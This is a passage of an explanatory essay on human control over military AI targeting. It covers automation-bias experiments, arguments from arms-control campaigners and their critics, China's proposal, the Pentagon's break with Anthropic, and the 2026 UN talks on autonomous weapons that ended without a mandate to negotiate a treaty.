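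A second study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues, 2024), dealt more directly with the decision to kill. Participants briefly saw images of possible targets and were asked to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. They reversed themselves in most of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

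Neither study used trained crews with real lives at stake. Soldiers might be more careful, but they might also be more tired and frightened. Holbrook's robot was useless by design, whereas the military would presumably buy software that is usually right, and following its advice would often be reasonable. The harm comes from the cases where it is wrong. In an invented example, software nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who goes back to the original evidence might catch 7 of the errors, while one who has come to trust the software might catch only 1, and in both cases the records would show that a person had approved every strike.

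Both machine error and human error have caused fatal accidents. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending toward them. The passengers might have lived if the crew had trusted the computers more. The Vincennes case is a good argument for Groen, who wants commanders to have better information, although the crew already had that information and misread it under stress.

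Horowitz, who ran both the experiment and the revision of the directive, warned in 2026 about commanders who trust their dashboards too much. His concern applies directly to the headquarters Groen hopes for, where a commander sees the whole battle at a glance, because a clearer display gives people less reason to check the information behind it.

Speed makes the problem worse. In an Army exercise in the fall of 2020, according to the National Interest, forces went from detecting a target to attacking it in seconds with people still in the loop. In a few seconds, a person can stop an obvious mistake, such as a strike on a friendly position already marked on the map, but can't go back to the raw video or phone the unit that sent it.

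It is also unclear whose judgment should count when judgments conflict. Kemsley told a story from the wars in the former Yugoslavia, in which a senior air officer kept ordering an F-16 pilot to bomb a tank. The officer could see the tank by other means, but the pilot could not see it through the cloud, and his rules required him to see it with his own eyes. Groen hopes that shared data will give platoon leaders a better sense of what their commander wants, but Corbett feared that it would tempt generals to make the platoon leaders' decisions for them. The directive offers little help because, as Human Rights Watch complained, it does not make clear who determines the appropriate level of human judgment.

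Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a commander has exercised judgment or merely agreed with the software. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control over the department's AI and notes that opaque algorithms are hard to govern inside a secretive institution. The military is better placed to find out. It could slip known errors into the target lists that staffs review in exercises, count how many they catch, and repeat the test with half the time. If a staff catches almost none, its approval adds little to the software's choice. Groen insists on testing AI, and that testing should extend to the people who use it.

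## How arms-control advocates answer the case for speed

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons do not seem to have answered Groen by name, though they have often answered the view that armed forces need machines to keep up. The clearest use of his words came from opponents of a treaty. In *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela cited his remark of 25 May 2022 about how mundane most military AI is. Nasu taught law at the US Military Academy at West Point, and Korpela, a colonel, directed its robotics research center. They, rather than Groen, argued that a ban would fail to restrain dangerous states, weaken law-abiding ones and lead to civilian deaths.

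The main campaign group is Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded. Its *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems*, issued in June 2021 while Groen was running the JAIC, called on states to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that use sensors to target human beings. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, provided that operators understood them and could limit the circumstances of their use. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles, the best example of a weapon that needs machine speed, would probably remain legal because it aims at equipment and its crew can switch it off. Nasu and Korpela wrote against a general ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so some of their objections do not apply to this narrower proposal.

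### Control at the time of attack

Campaigners' most direct answer to the case for speed is about when a person makes the decision. In a statement to diplomats in May 2025, Human Rights Watch accepted that absolute human control is unnecessary, but said that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before". It doubted two common substitutes, kill switches and limits set in advance, such as an area or a type of target. A kill switch helps only if the operator has time to use it. Preset limits depend on the quality of the information behind them, and become less reliable as that information ages.

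The rule of proportionality in international humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both the expected harm and the advantage can change quickly. Suppose that at 6 a.m. a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack armored vehicles on a road at any time in the next four hours. No civilians are on the road, and the vehicles are on their way to a battle. By 9 a.m. the battle is over and buses full of refugees are driving among the vehicles. An attack would now do more harm for less advantage, but the weapon is still following the 6 a.m. settings. An operator watching the road could stop it with a minute's warning, but probably not with two seconds'.

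Groen made a similar complaint about headquarters, where he had briefed commanders from a chart drawn the day before. A weapon that attacks on old instructions also relies on outdated information, and nobody is left to notice that it is wrong. A kill switch is least useful in the fights Groen describes, in which seconds decide the outcome.

Speed makes human control harder to maintain even when people approve every target. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, states that investigative journalists have found that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Split equally among 50 officers, that would allow each officer three minutes per target. With 10 officers, each would have 36 seconds, which leaves little time to resist automation bias.

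Nasu and Korpela trust technology to solve much of this. Weapons could carry sensors, share the data with others in a swarm, and suspend an attack when civilians appear or the target does not match its description. Such weapons could also strike at close range with less explosive. In the invented example, one might detect the buses when its commander, miles away, could not see them. If it broke off whenever it detected a civilian, it would not have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

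This is a serious humanitarian argument, and campaigners should want the sensors. But Nasu and Korpela described what such weapons could do and gave no test results. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch doubts that machines can read the subtle signs of a person's intent, which can be all that separates a civilian from a fighter. An army might also be reluctant to buy a weapon that could call off its attack whenever a bus passed. The campaign's proposal would allow sensors that call off an attack, so a treaty based on it need not deprive civilians of that protection.

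Some states would allow autonomous weapons only in places without civilians. Human Rights Watch distrusts that compromise because of what happened with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Defenders of cluster munitions often said the weapons would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them used them repeatedly in cities and towns.

### Law, blame and dignity

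Nasu and Korpela also argue that existing law is enough. It already prohibits autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and anyone who uses a weapon knowing that it cannot reliably be aimed at lawful targets commits a war crime, so a treaty against indiscriminate weapons would add nothing. They point out that surface-to-air missiles and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike, are legal even though they can operate without a person once activated.

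Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, but a ban on unpredictable weapons doesn't specify how predictable a weapon must be, how long it may search for targets or whether anyone must be able to recall it. A treaty could settle those points. The campaign told states in 2021 that they already had enough guiding principles and political declarations, and that the law has to develop as society does.

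The existing rules also rely heavily on states to check their own weapons. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), complains that China reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons and other major powers are similarly secretive. This secrecy weakens the claim that existing law is enough, though it would also weaken a treaty without inspections.

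In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN experts in March, Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Human Rights Watch fears that in practice no one could hold an operator or developer responsible, because the software is too opaque and unpredictable. Nasu and Korpela see no accountability gap, because people decide whether to arm a system, with what, and where to send it, and their state answers for the result.

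A state can pay compensation but cannot be imprisoned. The war crime that Nasu and Korpela describe requires the user to know that the weapon is unreliable. A commander who honestly trusted a weapon that had passed its tests would not be guilty of it, however many people the weapon killed by mistake. A pilot who makes an honest mistake may also escape punishment, but investigators can ask him what he saw and why he fired. They may be unable to determine from the software why an autonomous weapon fired. Deveraux's proposals for set rules on authority and investigation would help here, with or without a treaty.

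The argument from dignity is different because it would still apply however much the software improved. Campaigners hold that a machine should not kill a person based on sensor data, even if it picks its targets accurately. Groen's own case for human judgment does not rest on such a principle.

Nasu and Korpela reply that no missile can make a moral choice, and nobody bans missiles for that reason. Campaigners can answer that they want to prohibit the targeting of people, and that most of the older autonomous weapons attack equipment. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction by excluding weapons that target people from its exemption for fast defense. But it is hard to explain why being killed by a weapon that selects its target by sensor is a greater indignity than being killed by an artillery shell fired at a map reference. The hardest question for campaigners is probably why their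 principle should matter more than the lives saved if an autonomous weapon did kill fewer civilians.

### Whether rivals would comply

The case for speed is strongest if only one side accepts limits. Nasu and Korpela argued that states investing heavily in autonomous weapons were unlikely to join a ban, while those that joined would give up technology that could decide a fast-moving war. Groen's accusation about Chinese exports of autonomous systems also supports this argument. Scharre's worry that each side automates because the other does strengthens the campaigners' reply. A shared rule could give both sides more time, while neither can safely slow down alone.

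China says it wants some weapons banned. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed a legal prohibition modeled on the existing protocol against blinding lasers. It would cover weapons with all five of these characteristics:

- They carry enough of a lethal payload to kill.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
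- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn by themselves and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

Few generals would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover a weapon that had an off switch or whose software stopped learning before launch. Mako calls the ban's scope remarkably narrow and notes that it leaves out many systems Beijing is developing. By Nasu and Korpela's reasoning, existing law already forbids much of what the ban would cover, since a weapon would have to kill indiscriminately to be banned.

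China's proposal says people must be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time, which is more demanding than its ban. Read literally, this requirement would exclude radar-homing missiles that nobody can call back, which the US directive permits. But each country would choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so this part of the proposal would bind nobody. Washington could test how serious Beijing is by offering to make the requirement binding on both countries, though the United States would then have to give up some of its missiles.

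China has been just as careful about timing. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The following month, according to Mako, 156 states voted for a UN resolution urging progress toward one. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against. By November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, China was among the states that had expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. This position carried little risk for China as long as Russia was likely to object.

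Nasu and Korpela were right about Russia and perhaps about what China would do with its weapons. But their division between law-abiding and rogue states fits the diplomacy badly, because the United States has opposed binding rules more openly than China has. Neither country signed a recent declaration on military AI, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays the explanation that both fear a rival would break the rules or benefit while others kept them. Such fears are a good reason to want verification but a weaker reason to refuse to negotiate, since verification is one of the things states would negotiate.

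### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, though he allowed that the country might need them one day. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that it needed the models for all lawful uses and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

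On 27 February the department rejected Anthropic's limits. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the company designated a "supply chain risk" and quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

The department has a point that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But an "any lawful use" standard protects civilians only as far as the law does, and the United States was resisting new law in Geneva at the same time. Amodei's objection would no longer apply once the technology matured, and neither would Groen's reason for focusing on decision support in 2021.

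Human Rights Watch saw the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. It added that a January 2026 department memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. This overstates the memo's effect, because Directive 3000.09 still contained the requirement. However, a memo that puts speed first may lead officers to take the requirement less seriously.

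Some of the pressure for meaningful human control comes from military officers such as Major DiNapoli. DiNapoli's warning about secrecy also applies to the new contracts. The Pentagon can promise to use a model lawfully, but outsiders have few ways to check whether it does.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Since 2024, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems had been drafting elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allowed states to discuss rules without agreeing to be bound by them. The December 2025 version of the group's *Rolling text* described an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does.

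By the final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the draft contained much of what campaigners wanted. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the draft's paragraph on human control and judgment, which called for a responsible chain of command and for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The paragraph also required that only a person could change the weapon's targets or mission, and that people be able to deactivate it. Most of these measures resemble those in Directive 3000.09 and those Deveraux calls for. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, but Human Rights Watch was willing to leave that ban for later negotiations.

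Much of the argument was about whether to use "shall" or "should". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might weaken duties states already had. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to another UN transcript, Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

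The report went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened on 16 November. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots had counted 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and asked for a treaty within a year. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on that timetable. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR coverage cited in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

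Magnus Løvold followed the drafting for Lex International, a group that favors a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the proposal shrank as follows:

| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
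| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

States adopted the final version before dawn on 21 November, and the experts will report back in 2028. The instrument may be binding or optional. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favourably. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately.

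Løvold blames both Moscow and Washington. But according to Bot Mutiny, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Other countries shared the United States' reluctance. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, and France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

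Article 8 of the convention gives campaigners another route. As Stop Killer Robots explains it, any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference must follow if at least 65 parties agree. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Nasu and Korpela warned that the resulting treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. The campaign answers that states that still value international law should go ahead without the others. It is doubtful whether 65 would do so over Russian and American objections. In November even Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, which had led the push for a treaty, softened their demands in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing.
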